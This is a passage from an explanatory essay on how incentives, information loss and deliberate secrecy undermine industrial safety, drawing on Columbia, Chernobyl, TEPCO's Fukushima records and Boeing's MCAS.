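In *Risky Rewards* (2015), Andrew Hopkins and Sarah Maslen studied bonus schemes at companies in hazardous industries. They argued that bonuses influence managers, partly because people take them as a sign of approval, and that schemes built on injury rates can distract them from preventing disasters. They also pointed to long-term share awards, which are often worth more than the annual bonus and usually depend on shareholder returns. Improving only the safety part of the annual bonus may therefore leave most of an executive's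 incentives unchanged.

### Financial pressure and safety across many companies

Unlike the accounts of Texas City and Transocean, statistical studies of many companies include some that never had a disaster. Most of these studies count injuries rather than disasters, because disasters are too rare.

In *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2017), Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel compared injury records from US workplaces with stock analysts' profit forecasts for their parent companies. Injury rates were roughly 5 to 15 per cent higher when a company met or just beat its forecast than when it missed or comfortably beat it. A company that lands just above a forecast is more likely to have made a special effort to reach it. Those companies also showed signs of heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending. The link between injuries and forecasts was weaker where unions were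 stronger. Some other difference between the companies could explain the pattern, and the study did not measure what executives intended.

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), by Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw, offers stronger evidence of a cause. They found that injury rates rose with a company's debt and after its cash flow fell. To separate the effect of money from that of poor management, they studied changes in cash that had little to do with how well a company ran its workplaces, such as those from a temporary US tax break on profits brought home from abroad. Injury rates fell when companies received such windfalls. This supports the idea that companies short of money spend less on safety. It does not show that these cuts make explosions more likely, and at Texas City the reported injury rate improved while process safety got worse.

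Evidence from the nuclear industry suggests that a stronger profit motive does not always harm safety. When US states deregulated their electricity markets, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to companies that could keep whatever profit they made. Critics feared the new owners would neglect safety. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman compared changes at the sold reactors with changes over the same years at reactors that utilities kept. She found that safety did not deteriorate after the sales and improved on some measures, while the reactors produced more electricity.

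One likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. An owner who wants to sell more electricity has good reason to prevent faults that cause unplanned shutdowns, many of which could also lead to an accident. Reactors also operate under a strict regulator that can order them to close. Both pressures were weaker at Texas City, where the tower's gauge could be wrong for years without reducing production much. Hausman's study shows that a stronger profit motive need not make a dangerous plant less safe, but it measured only events short of a disaster, so it does not establish whether the sales changed the chance of a meltdown.

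### Changing what managers gain and lose

The most common proposal is to measure process safety directly. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommends using both leading and lagging indicators. Leading indicators track the work that prevents accidents, such as whether equipment is inspected by the due date. Lagging indicators track things that have already gone wrong, such as leaks and near misses. Leaks at Texas City rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, an increase far too large to be chance, although better reporting could account for part of it. An executive tracking leaks would have had a very different impression of the refinery from one tracking injuries.

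BP tracked leaks but did not use the figures to manage the refinery. Adding such measures to a bonus formula would draw more attention to them, but it would also give staff a reason to under-report leaks or mark inspections as complete without doing them. A company can reduce that problem by having independent inspectors check a sample of the work. It could also leave the indicators out of pay and use them to decide where to spend money.

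Other proposals apply to the decisions that produce the performance figures. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) wanted BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety, and the federal regulator to require companies to assess how mergers, reorganisations and budget cuts would affect safety. Such an assessment would have made someone examine the 25 per cent cut at Texas City before it took effect. It works only if reviewers can refuse a cut, since a company could otherwise complete the paperwork and go ahead.

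A company can also pay bonuses years later, or reclaim them after a disaster (clawback). In the earlier example, the manager who doubled her plant's risk gained about $100,000 in cost bonuses over five years and raised the chance of an explosion in that time by about one percentage point. To cancel out her gain, the company would have to put about $10 million of her pay at risk, which few plant managers will ever earn. Deferring pay for longer would help somewhat, because she would still stand to lose it if the plant exploded after she had moved on.

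These penalties make more sense for executives who are responsible for many plants. If an executive's budget doubles the risk at 100 plants, the chance of at least one explosion in five years rises from 63 to 87 per cent. A penalty of about $430,000 after an explosion would then offset a gain of $100,000. But a careful executive would still face the 63 per cent chance, so executives who had done nothing wrong would often be penalised. The penalty would also give everyone who stood to lose money a reason to dispute the cause of the accident.

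### Paul O'Neill at Alcoa

Alcoa, an American aluminium producer, is the usual example of a company whose chief executive put safety first and made money. The National Academies credit the company with a remarkable record of safety and profitability under Paul O'Neill between 1989 and 2000, and quote him as saying that safety should be a prerequisite and never a priority. His example is good evidence that a company can take worker safety seriously without ruining its finances, but much weaker evidence about disasters.

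Alcoa is only one company, and it is remembered because it did well. O'Neill may have improved safety and profits through better management in general, so a company that copied only his emphasis on injuries might gain little. BP also emphasised personal safety and greatly reduced its injury rates, and the Baker Panel judged the company's personal safety management system relatively effective.

Even twelve years without an explosion at Alcoa would be very little evidence that O'Neill had made explosions less likely. A plant with a yearly risk of 1 in 500 has a 97.6 per cent chance of going twelve years without one, and halving the risk would raise that chance only to 98.8 per cent. To find out whether he reduced the risk, a researcher would need Alcoa's records of leaks, equipment failures and overdue inspections from before and after he arrived.

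## How bad news fails to reach the people who decide

Executives depend on other people to tell them about leaks and overdue inspections. Sometimes a subordinate hides the bad news, but it can also get lost without anyone deciding to conceal it. Vaughan called this unintended loss structural secrecy and attributed it to an organisation's hierarchy, its paperwork and the scattering of knowledge among separate groups.

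### How information gets lost

Specialists often each know only part of a problem. At a chemical plant, a mechanic may notice that a pump vibrates more than it used to, a buyer may know that the bearings now come from a cheaper supplier, and a shift supervisor may know that operators have started running the pump faster. None of them has much reason to raise an alarm, and nobody knows all three facts. Kroll and colleagues argue that when an organisation's knowledge of risk is fragmented like this, people can wrongly believe they have the system under control.

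Technical reports tend to lose their caveats on the way to senior managers, who can't read every report in full. Each level of management shortens what it receives, and qualifications are easier to cut than the conclusion. If a report contains ten caveats and each of four levels passes on 80 per cent of those it receives, only about four will reach the top.

Formal channels also filter out hunches. An engineer filling in a reporting form may have to name the requirement that a part has failed to meet, and one who only thinks that something looks wrong has nothing to enter. Organisations have good reason to ask for evidence, because hunches are often wrong. But evidence is usually weakest when a problem is new, which is also when there is most time to deal with it.

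Other employees have something definite to report but keep quiet. When this is widespread, the management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken call it organisational silence. In *Organizational Silence* (2000), they argued that employees come to share the beliefs that speaking up about problems is dangerous and that it isn't worth the effort. They traced both beliefs partly to managers who fear criticism, regard disagreement as unhealthy, and assume that employees are self-interested and that management knows best. Such managers tend to keep decisions to themselves and react badly to complaints. The article proposes this theory but does not test it. If the theory is right, promising not to punish people would only partly solve the problem, because employees who expect to be ignored would still have no reason to speak.

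### Westrum's three types of organisation

The American sociologist Ron Westrum classified organisations by how they handle information, in a scheme that IT Revolution's *Westrum's Organizational Model in Tech Orgs* dates to 1988. In a pathological organisation, people are preoccupied with power and hoard or distort information out of fear or to make themselves look better. In a bureaucratic one, they protect their departments and follow their own rules. In a generative one, they put the organisation's mission first.

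DORA's *Generative organizational culture*, a guide for software teams, includes Westrum's table of the three types of organisation, which lists how each treats messengers. Suppose a technician tells a manager that an alarm has failed twice. In a pathological organisation, the manager punishes him, perhaps by reprimanding him for testing the alarm without permission. In a bureaucratic organisation, the manager neglects him, perhaps by saying that alarms are another department's responsibility. A generative organisation trains its messengers, so the manager would have someone check the alarm and show the technician how to report the next fault.

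Westrum's central claim is that leaders' preoccupations produce an organisation's type of culture, because the workforce responds to what leaders reward and punish. Researchers have not tested this claim thoroughly. Westrum drew on case studies and some systematic research that linked how an organisation handles information to its error reporting and performance, and he accepted that the link between culture and safety was not yet definitive and needed more study.

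Geraghty reports in *Westrum's Organisational Cultural Typologies* that later surveys of software companies linked generative cultures to better software delivery. Good software delivery does not imply fewer accidents, and the correlation does not show what leaders contributed. Leaders of successful companies may find it easier to be relaxed about bad news. A better test would track whether staff at many organisations report more or fewer problems after a change of chief executive.

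Most organisations also don't fit a single type, since one manager may welcome bad news and the next may resent it. The types are more useful for describing how people respond to a particular warning. NASA's response to the damage to the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 looks largely bureaucratic. Nobody punished the worried engineers, but managers asked whether their request met a formal requirement rather than whether it made sense.

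### The foam strike on Columbia

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003 for a 16-day science mission. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off its external fuel tank and made a hole in the heat-resistant panels on the front edge of the left wing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, superheated air got in through the hole and melted the aluminium structure inside. The shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) uses emails, logs and recordings of meetings to reconstruct what NASA's managers and engineers knew during the flight.

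The shuttle's designers had not expected foam to hit it, but foam from the same part of the tank had come off on about 10 per cent of the flights for which NASA had pictures. In October 2002 a piece struck one of the boosters. Managers classified that event as less serious than earlier losses of this kind and cleared the next flight with few questions. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing Columbia's mission, reread their reasoning on 21 January and called it "lousy" in an email to her boss.

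NASA was working toward a deadline of 19 February 2004 to launch Node 2, a module that would complete the American core of the International Space Station. The shuttle and station programme managers briefed NASA's administrator every month, and typically more than half of their slides covered the number of spare days before that launch. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. The plan required four shuttle launches in the final five months before the deadline, about the same pace as in 1985, the year before Challenger was lost.

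NASA's rules required it to resolve serious problems before the next flight, which was due in about a month. If Ham's team had decided that foam was dangerous, that flight would have been delayed, and Node 2 might have been too. The board thought her emails showed that her attention had moved from Columbia to later flights. That reading is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that she turned down pictures of the wing to protect the schedule.

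### Three requests for pictures

Photo analysts noticed the strike on the morning of 17 January. None of NASA's cameras had a clear view of the impact, and one was out of focus because of a badly maintained lens. By that afternoon, before any analysis had started, shuttle managers had indicated that they saw no safety issue and no need for a review over the holiday weekend, according to the part of the board's account reprinted by Spaceflight Now. Boeing's engineers worked through the weekend anyway. They were part of a new Debris Assessment Team with engineers from NASA and United Space Alliance, the contractor that helped run the shuttle.

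The US military could photograph a shuttle in orbit, and three people asked NASA to arrange this. Bob Page, who led the photo analysts, made the first request on 17 January to Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at the Kennedy Space Center. Hale agreed to look into it but didn't call a Defense Department contact until five days later. On 21 January Bob White, a United Space Alliance manager whose employees were on the debris team, asked NASA's Lambert Austin what it would take to get pictures, and Austin asked a military office. That afternoon Rodney Rocha, the debris team's co-chair from NASA, emailed his engineering manager, Paul Shack, to ask whether they could "petition (beg)" for outside help.

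Austin told Ham about the calls on the morning of 22 January. Ham asked several managers whether any of them had a "requirement" for pictures, and none did. At 8:30 NASA cancelled the request to the military, less than 90 minutes after making it. Ham did not ask the engineers who were analysing the strike, and she later said publicly that she hadn't known they wanted pictures.

That cancellation ended the first two requests. Rocha's request also failed. Shack told him only that the shuttle's engineering office was not asking for outside pictures. The debris team took this answer as a final refusal of its own request, although it was partly a response to Hale's call. A contractor's manager had told Pam Madera, the team's other co-chair, that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need". When the board later asked team members what this meant, most shrugged. They needed pictures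 to find out how serious the damage was, but they couldn't get them without first showing that it was serious. NASA had put the burden of proof on the people who feared danger, as it had on the eve of Challenger's launch.

Rocha wrote an email calling the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He printed it and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it, because he did not want to bypass his managers. The next day Barbara Conte, who worked in mission operations, offered to pursue the request through her own department. Rocha declined, since he expected managers to refuse again without definite data. Conte and a colleague still raised the matter with a flight director, who made enquiries and called it "a dead issue". On 29 January a senior official at headquarters agreed to accept military pictures, but only as a low priority, and nobody took any.

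Security rules may have made the refusal easier. No one in the mission's operational chain of command was cleared to know what the country's best cameras could do, and the board found no sign that anyone had tried to learn how good the pictures would be. Even so, managers argued that earlier pictures had been too poor to help.

### How doubt dropped out of the briefing

Without pictures, the debris team had to estimate the damage using Crater, a computer model that predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Engineers had tested the model with pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, but the piece that hit Columbia was about 1,200 cubic inches. Crater predicted that the debris would go through the full thickness of a tile. The engineers discounted this because the model had exaggerated damage in small tests and did not account for the tiles' dense lower layer. A similar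 model for the wing's front edge, based on tests with ice, also suggested that debris might penetrate at some angles, but the engineers reasoned that foam was lighter than ice and would do less harm.

The team presented its findings on 24 January. One of Boeing's slides was titled "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". Someone who read only the title would have concluded that the true damage was probably less than the model predicted. The slide's last line gave the volume that the engineers then assumed for the foam, 1,920 cubic inches, and the volume used in testing, 3 cubic inches. Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information, pointed out that this 640-fold difference made the model largely irrelevant, and that the slide used "significant" or "significantly" five times without a clear meaning.

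The briefing lasted 40 minutes. An hour after it began, Don McCormack, who ran the engineering support room, summarized it aloud for Ham's team in about three minutes, using none of the slides. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the foam and where it had hit, but said the analysis showed no danger to the flight. Ham asked several times whether this meant the only consequence would be repairs after landing, and McCormack agreed that it did. Nobody asked a technical question, and the official minutes did not mention the strike. The night before, mission control had told the crew that there was "absolutely no concern" about re-entry.

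Engineers also filtered the news. Robert Daugherty, a landing-gear specialist at NASA's Langley Research Center, arranged simulations of a landing with two flat tyres, in case heat had damaged the wheel well. He sent his favourable results to a wide group that included Rocha, but shared the worst ones only with his managers and a few engineers. Members of the debris team told the board they had feared that colleagues and managers would ridicule them if they argued too strongly.

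After the accident, programme managers said that engineers with a safety concern had been obliged to tell them. The record gives this defence some support. The debris team formally concluded that its analysis showed no danger to the flight, and on 26 January Rocha himself wrote that the last case they had examined showed none either. Nobody told Ham that Columbia was likely to be lost. But she knew that foam could be dangerous, because Austin had written to her on 22 January that it could do enough damage to cause structural failure. She didn't learn how little evidence supported the reassuring answer in this case, and a few questions on 24 January might have brought that out. The board therefore held that managers' duty to create ways for engineers to be heard was at least as great as the engineers' duty to speak up.

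### Why a low error count can be a bad sign

Ham's team could take the lack of objections as a sign that all was well. Amy Edmondson, an American researcher who studies teams, found a similar problem with error counts in hospitals. She had expected better nursing teams to make fewer medication errors. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) covers her study of eight units in two hospitals. Staff completed a questionnaire about their manager and their teamwork. Over about six months, medical researchers counted medication errors using patients' records and what staff told them.

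The better-led units had more recorded errors. Edmondson suspected that their nurses were more willing to talk about mistakes. To test this, a second researcher observed the units and interviewed staff without knowing the error counts or the questionnaire results. The units he found most open also tended to have the highest error counts. In the less open units, nurses expected to be blamed if they admitted a mistake.

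Suppose one hospital ward makes 40 errors in a year and reports 30 of them, while another makes 60 and reports 12. A director who sees only the reports will think the second ward is more than twice as safe, when it makes 50% more errors. If she praises the second ward's manager, nurses on the first will learn to report less.

Eight units is a small sample, and Edmondson had no complete record of actual errors. The better-led units might have had sicker patients who needed more drugs, giving nurses more chances to make mistakes. The interviews make her explanation more convincing, because the person who found the difference in openness didn't know the error counts. The study is good evidence that counts of reported errors can mislead, but it doesn't show how often they do.

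A high count is also hard to interpret because, as with the leaks at Texas City, it may come from more faults or from better reporting. Managers can get some idea of which by comparing reports with events that are hard to leave out, such as fires or hospital admissions. If reports of minor problems fall by half while serious events stay the same, people have probably stopped reporting. This is why aviation authorities invite confidential reports of small errors and do not treat a lack of reports as proof of safety.

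### Triage and suppression

Turning down a concern is not in itself a sign of a poor safety culture, because leaders can't act on every worry. NASA's list of critical items for the shuttle contained 5,396 hazards. In 4,222 cases, a failure could destroy the orbiter and kill its crew, and NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of these. The shuttle would never have launched if managers had stopped the programme over every listed hazard.

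In a hospital emergency department, a triage nurse looks at each patient briefly, decides how urgent the case is, and may ask some to wait for hours. Managers can treat concerns the same way if someone who understands the subject considers each one, records the reason for the decision, and tells the person who raised it what new evidence would change the answer. People suppress a concern when they stop it before anyone has judged whether it is right. They may have no bad intentions and may not even know they have done it.

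By this test, NASA's managers suppressed the request for pictures. Ham checked whether there was a requirement for them and who wanted them, but not why. She and other managers also relied on Calvin Schomburg, an engineer who told them that any damage would only need repairs after landing. Schomburg was an expert on the tiles, not on the panels at the front of the wing, and nobody asked whether his advice covered both.

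Ham had one argument that, if true, would have been a good reason to turn the request down. According to notes obtained by the board, she said that even if the pictures showed damage, "we couldn't do anything about it", and a check that can't change any decision is rarely worth making. But while Columbia was in orbit, managers did not investigate whether she was right.

NASA studied the question after the accident and concluded that a rescue would have been difficult but feasible. Crews working around the clock could have had another shuttle, Atlantis, ready by 10 February, and Columbia's astronauts could have made their supplies last until the 15th. The plan depended on NASA knowing for certain about the damage before 22 January. Pictures requested on 21 January would therefore probably have come too late, but Page's request on 17 January was early enough. Atlantis would also have flown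 with the same kind of foam on its tank. Checking for damage would have demanded far less than a rescue. Columbia would have had to turn its wing towards the camera and interrupt some experiments.

Triage needn't take much time. If a plant's employees raise 200 concerns a year and an engineer spends an hour on each, triage takes about five working weeks. Investigating every concern for a full week would keep about four engineers busy all year. Most plants could spare an engineer for those five weeks, and triage would give them a reasoned way to choose which concerns to investigate for a full week.

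## When organisations conceal hazards on purpose

Deliberate secrecy occurs when someone who knows of a hazard decides to withhold information about it from certain people, unlike the Columbia case, where NASA's managers lost the warning without meaning to hide it. The reasons may be security, commercial, legal or reputational. Some are good, which makes it harder for outsiders to spot the bad ones.

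### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

Navies keep secret how deep their submarines can dive, and a company that stores explosives won't disclose which gate lacks a camera. A laboratory may withhold a method that could be used to make a disease more contagious. A manufacturer that spent years developing a catalyst would lose much of its investment if competitors learned how to make it. People also speak more frankly in private, so reactor operators keep their reviews of one another's plants confidential.

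Other secrets mainly protect the organisation that keeps them. A refinery manager may want to keep a fire out of the local newspaper. A company's lawyers may advise engineers not to write memos calling a part defective, because an injured customer could use them in court. A project leader may delay telling the regulator about a failed test until the product has its licence.

The same secrecy rule can protect a site from attack and hide its hazards from the public. Suppose a company stores ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can also be made into a bomb. To keep thieves from learning the layout and the guards' hours, it makes every document about the warehouse confidential. An inspector then finds that the sprinklers don't work, and his report becomes confidential too. If the neighbours ask about fire safety, the manager can truthfully reply that security rules forbid her to answer. She also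 avoids an awkward public meeting and an expensive repair. Without reading the file, the neighbours can't tell whether she cares more about security or about avoiding the meeting and the repair.

The company can separate the two purposes by asking whether the reason for a secret applies to each person it excludes. Fear of theft is a reason to keep the layout from the public, but not from the fire brigade, whose crews would have to enter the burning building. Some reasons are also temporary, as when a software company keeps quiet about a flaw that criminals could exploit, which it may do only until a fix is ready. It helps if the person who decides what stays secret would not have to pay for the repair or take the blame.

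### The control rods at Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, reactor 4 at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded seconds after an operator pressed the button to shut it down. The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type that used graphite to sustain the chain reaction and water to carry away the heat. The organisations that designed it had known for more than two years that its shutdown rods could briefly increase the power, but the operators did not know this.

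The rods contained a material that absorbs neutrons, the particles that keep a chain reaction going. Below each rod hung a length of graphite, which kept water out of the channel when the rod was up, because water also absorbs some neutrons. When an operator raised a rod fully, the graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. Lowering the rod replaced this water with graphite, so for the first few seconds the bottom of the core absorbed fewer neutrons and its power rose. The effect was small if only a few rods were fully raised, but it could be large if nearly all of them were.

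The reactor's second weakness was that, under some conditions, extra steam raised the power, which produced more steam. This happened because steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water. The control rods also took 18 seconds to go all the way in, which was slow for a reactor whose power could climb this fast.

Both weaknesses had appeared before. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) includes the findings of a Soviet commission that re-examined the disaster. According to the commission, an accident at the first large RBMK, near Leningrad, released radioactive material on 30 November 1975. The responsible ministry then appointed specialists, who understood that the reactor's design had caused the accident. In 1976 they called for more work on the effect of steam and on whether the emergency shutdown system was adequate. The official explanation, however, was a manufacturing defect in one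 fuel channel, and the people in charge of running RBMK plants did not learn the real cause.

In late 1983, start-up tests at two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other Chernobyl's reactor 4, revealed the effect of the rods. The Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, which supervised the science behind the RBMK, warned that the effect was extremely dangerous. The specialists proposed redesigning the rods and, in the meantime, limiting the number of rods operators could raise fully. In 1984 the chief design organisation told every RBMK plant that it intended to set this limit at 150 of the 211 rods. It never set the limit, and nobody explained the danger to the operators.

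The operators did have a related rule to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, which they believed was meant to keep the power evenly spread. On the night of the accident, they were testing whether a turbine that was slowing down could still power the cooling pumps. The power had dropped unexpectedly, and they raised more rods to bring it back up. The equivalent of eight rods remained in the core, according to later calculations. The control room didn't display this figure directly, and the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres away and took 10 to 15 minutes. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the shutdown button, and three seconds later alarms showed the power surging.

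It is easier to show that the designers failed to communicate the danger than that they meant to hide it, because they did write to the plants in 1984. The IAEA's advisory group mainly blamed poor communication and a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never arise. The Soviet commission thought the designers knew of the flaws but had not worked out how bad the consequences could be. The false explanation of the Leningrad accident looks more deliberate.

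Soviet leaders wanted electricity quickly. Nikolai Steinberg, who chaired the commission, told Nuclear Engineering International that the country was expanding nuclear power to free oil and gas for export. Soviet factories could not make enough of the large steel vessels that a safer type of reactor needed, but they could easily supply parts for the RBMK. The same priority shaped the emergency system, whose designers avoided sudden shutdowns in most emergencies because each reactor supplied a large share of the power on its grid. Admitting the fault would have meant stopping reactors to modify them.

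After the accident, the concealment was deliberate. According to Steinberg, the Kurchatov Institute considered 13 explanations in May and June 1986 and confirmed only one, that the rods set off the surge. It then prepared the report that Soviet scientists presented to the IAEA in Vienna that August. The report blamed "an extremely improbable combination of violations", according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). It also admitted some design faults, as the headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* indicates, but it left out the rods. Foreign analysts worked out the rods' effect independently, and Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987. Steinberg assumes, but does not claim to know, that the ministry behind the RBMK, which also built the country's nuclear weapons and ran closed cities, persuaded the government to protect the industry's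 reputation.

Military secrecy gave that ministry a respectable reason to shut out outsiders, and in this case it also shielded the designers. When Steinberg's commission began work, the design bureau and the Kurchatov Institute refused to hand over the data recorded at the plant, even though the investigators were government inspectors and the plant was a civilian power station. A deputy chairman of the Soviet Supreme Court let them copy the original records, which were radioactive, from the criminal case instead.

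The operators' best-known defender was Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test. A Soviet court sentenced him to ten years in prison. In an article for Nuclear Engineering International, he accepted that his staff had let the number of rods fall to eight, but said they had no way to see this. He calculated that the seven missing rods strengthened the effect of steam by only about a twentieth. His point about the steam is fair, but he left out the other effect of raising rods fully, which was that each one added to the number that would push water out of the bottom of the core.

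The IAEA's advisory group withdrew several of its earlier accusations against the operators. In 1986, for instance, it had accepted a Soviet statement that the rules forbade running the reactor below 700 megawatts of heat, but no such rule existed. The group still thought the operators had acted badly, above all by improvising changes to the test when the reactor was not in the planned state.

If the operators had known what the rods could do, they might have abandoned the test. They had already run the reactor below the 15-rod limit for several hours the previous day, and the commission assumed they did so knowingly. People are more willing to break a rule about keeping power evenly spread than one that stops the shutdown button from blowing up the reactor. But the warning would have had to reach them early, because the commission provisionally estimated that the reactor was already impossible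 to shut down safely almost an hour before anyone pressed the button.

Telling the operators about the hazard would not have made the reactor safe. The commission described how the same conditions could arise without anyone making a mistake. If the reactor automatically cut its power, the number of rods in the core could fall below 15 within about an hour, and shutting the reactor down could then destroy it. The Soviet nuclear regulator, which was only three years old and belonged to the same state apparatus that built the plants, could not force a redesign. Disclosure would have helped most if it had reached someone with the power to close the reactors until engineers had changed the rods.

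### TEPCO's inspection records and tsunami estimate

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) hid faults from the regulator for years before three reactors melted down at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The hidden faults did not cause the meltdowns, which happened after a tsunami flooded the plant on 11 March 2011 and disabled most of its emergency power.

In July 2000 Kei Sugaoka, an inspector who had worked for the American manufacturer General Electric, wrote to the Japanese government about cracks he had found at Fukushima Daiichi in 1989. He said TEPCO had wanted them edited out of an inspection video. The regulator took two years to make the matter public and in the meantime gave TEPCO his name. In August 2002 it announced 29 suspected cases of false records at three TEPCO plants, many of them about cracks in the steel parts inside reactors. Investigators then found that in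 the early 1990s staff had secretly pumped air into a reactor's containment, the shell that holds in radioactive material, to make it pass a leak test. TEPCO's president and chairman resigned, and by April 2003 the company had shut down all 17 of its reactors for checks.

TEPCO said its engineers had trusted their own judgement that the cracks were harmless. This explanation had some merit, because Japan had no standard for how much wear a reactor part could safely have. Engineers who reported a small crack therefore risked a long shutdown while officials decided what to do, and the falsified records kept the reactors running. Japan introduced such a standard in 2003, which removed one reason to falsify records. The leak test is harder to excuse, because the containment had to work in an accident and the staff knew that it had not passed.

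TEPCO's tsunami estimate was a different sort of secret. In 2002 a government panel of earthquake experts concluded that a major tsunami could start anywhere along the ocean trench off Japan's north-east coast. TEPCO had checked Fukushima Daiichi against waves of 5.7 metres. In March 2008 its engineering subsidiary used the panel's assumption to calculate that water could reach 15.7 metres. The reactor buildings stood on ground 10 metres above the sea.

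Engineers took the 15.7-metre figure to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, in June 2008. They estimated that a sea wall would take about four years to build and cost several tens of billions of yen, or hundreds of millions of dollars. At the end of July, Muto decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the assumption behind the figure before TEPCO did anything. In February 2009 Masao Yoshida, a senior nuclear manager who was in charge of the plant by March 2011, mentioned at a meeting attended by the chairman and the president that some people expected a tsunami of about 14 metres. TEPCO gave the regulator the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

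The executives had reasons to wait besides scientific doubt. An earthquake in 2007 had shut down TEPCO's largest nuclear plant, and the company was losing money. One former manager told prosecutors that the company feared having to stop Fukushima Daiichi as well. Muto denied putting off protection for such reasons. In October 2012 TEPCO's own reform team acknowledged that the company had worried that new safety measures would alarm people near its plants, help those suing it, and lead to demands for a shutdown. The team was referring to precautions against severe accidents in general, not the 2008 estimate specifically, but it described the same fear of a shutdown that the former manager had reported.

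In 2012, an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament, the Diet, called the Fukushima nuclear accident man-made. Nuclear Engineering International's *a manmade accident* reported that the commission found "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulator served TEPCO, the company it was meant to control. The commission also described a "manipulative management culture at TEPCO", a phrase the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) quotes in its ten-year review. The Diet commission concluded that both TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the site could cut off all power.

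The regulator therefore can't blame everything on what TEPCO withheld. In 2009 TEPCO had shown it a lower estimate of about 9 metres, based on traces of a tsunami in the year 869. That was well above the official figure and high enough to swamp the pumps that cooled the reactors with seawater, but the regulator did not order any work. The ten-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident describes a "homework style" of regulation, in which the authority sets tasks and treats an operator that completes them as safe. It contrasts this with American rules that set an objective, such as protecting residents in an accident, and leave the method to the operator. TEPCO had completed its assigned work on tsunamis in 2002, so under the Japanese system it had little reason to report a higher estimate later.

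The courts disagreed about whether the estimate should have made the executives act. Prosecutors declined to bring charges, but a citizens' panel overruled them. Muto, the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata and the former vice president Ichiro Takekuro went on trial over the deaths of more than 40 people, most of them hospital patients who died after being evacuated. The three argued that the government panel's view was uncertain and that asking experts to check it was reasonable. The Tokyo District Court acquitted them in 2019, partly because it thought that only shutting down the plant would have been sure to prevent the accident and that the evidence was too weak to require a shutdown. An appeal court agreed in 2023. Katsumata died in 2024, and the Supreme Court made the other two acquittals final in March 2025.

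TEPCO's shareholders initially won in court. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen, then nearly $100 billion. It held that the government panel's assessment was reliable enough to require action, and that making the main buildings watertight could probably have prevented the disaster. The Tokyo High Court reversed this in June 2025, ruling that the executives could not have foreseen such a tsunami, and the shareholders said they would appeal. None of these judgments settles whether TEPCO should have given the regulator its tsunami estimate in 2008, because regulators ought to see some estimates that are too uncertain to justify closing a plant.

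It is also uncertain what earlier disclosure would have achieved. A wall begun in the summer of 2008 would have been finished in 2012, a year too late. In a separate case in 2022, the Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable, because a wall built to the 2008 estimate would probably not have kept out the much larger tsunami that came. Watertight doors and emergency generators on higher ground would have taken less time to install.

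The Tokai No. 2 nuclear plant, south of Fukushima, gives a better idea of what openness could have done. In 2007 Ibaraki Prefecture published its own tsunami estimate, and within four years the plant's owner responded by building a 6.1-metre wall around the seawater pumps. The 2011 tsunami reached about 5.4 metres there. Water got through a part that workers had not finished sealing and disabled one of the three emergency generators, but the other two kept running and the reactor cooled down safely. Tokai faced a much smaller wave than Fukushima did, so comparing the two is not a fair test of secrecy.

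### How Boeing presented MCAS

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people. A Lion Air flight fell into the sea off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed soon after take-off in March 2019. On both flights, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and software repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

Boeing had given the 737 larger engines to compete with a new fuel-efficient Airbus. Their size and position tended to lift the nose in some manoeuvres. To counter this, engineers added software called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the tail's horizontal surface to bring the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

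Airlines wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to fly the MAX after a short computer course, without time in a flight simulator. In 2011 Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million an aircraft if regulators required simulator training, which would have come to $150 million on Southwest's initial order of 150. In its final report on the MAX (2020), the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives described avoiding this training as one of the programme's main goals.

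The committee found that Boeing's employees understood that MCAS could threaten that goal. According to the minutes of a June 2013 meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training. Those present agreed to describe it to outsiders as part of an existing system and to use the name MCAS only internally. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed that pilots would react in four seconds. Several Boeing employees whose job included representing the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency.

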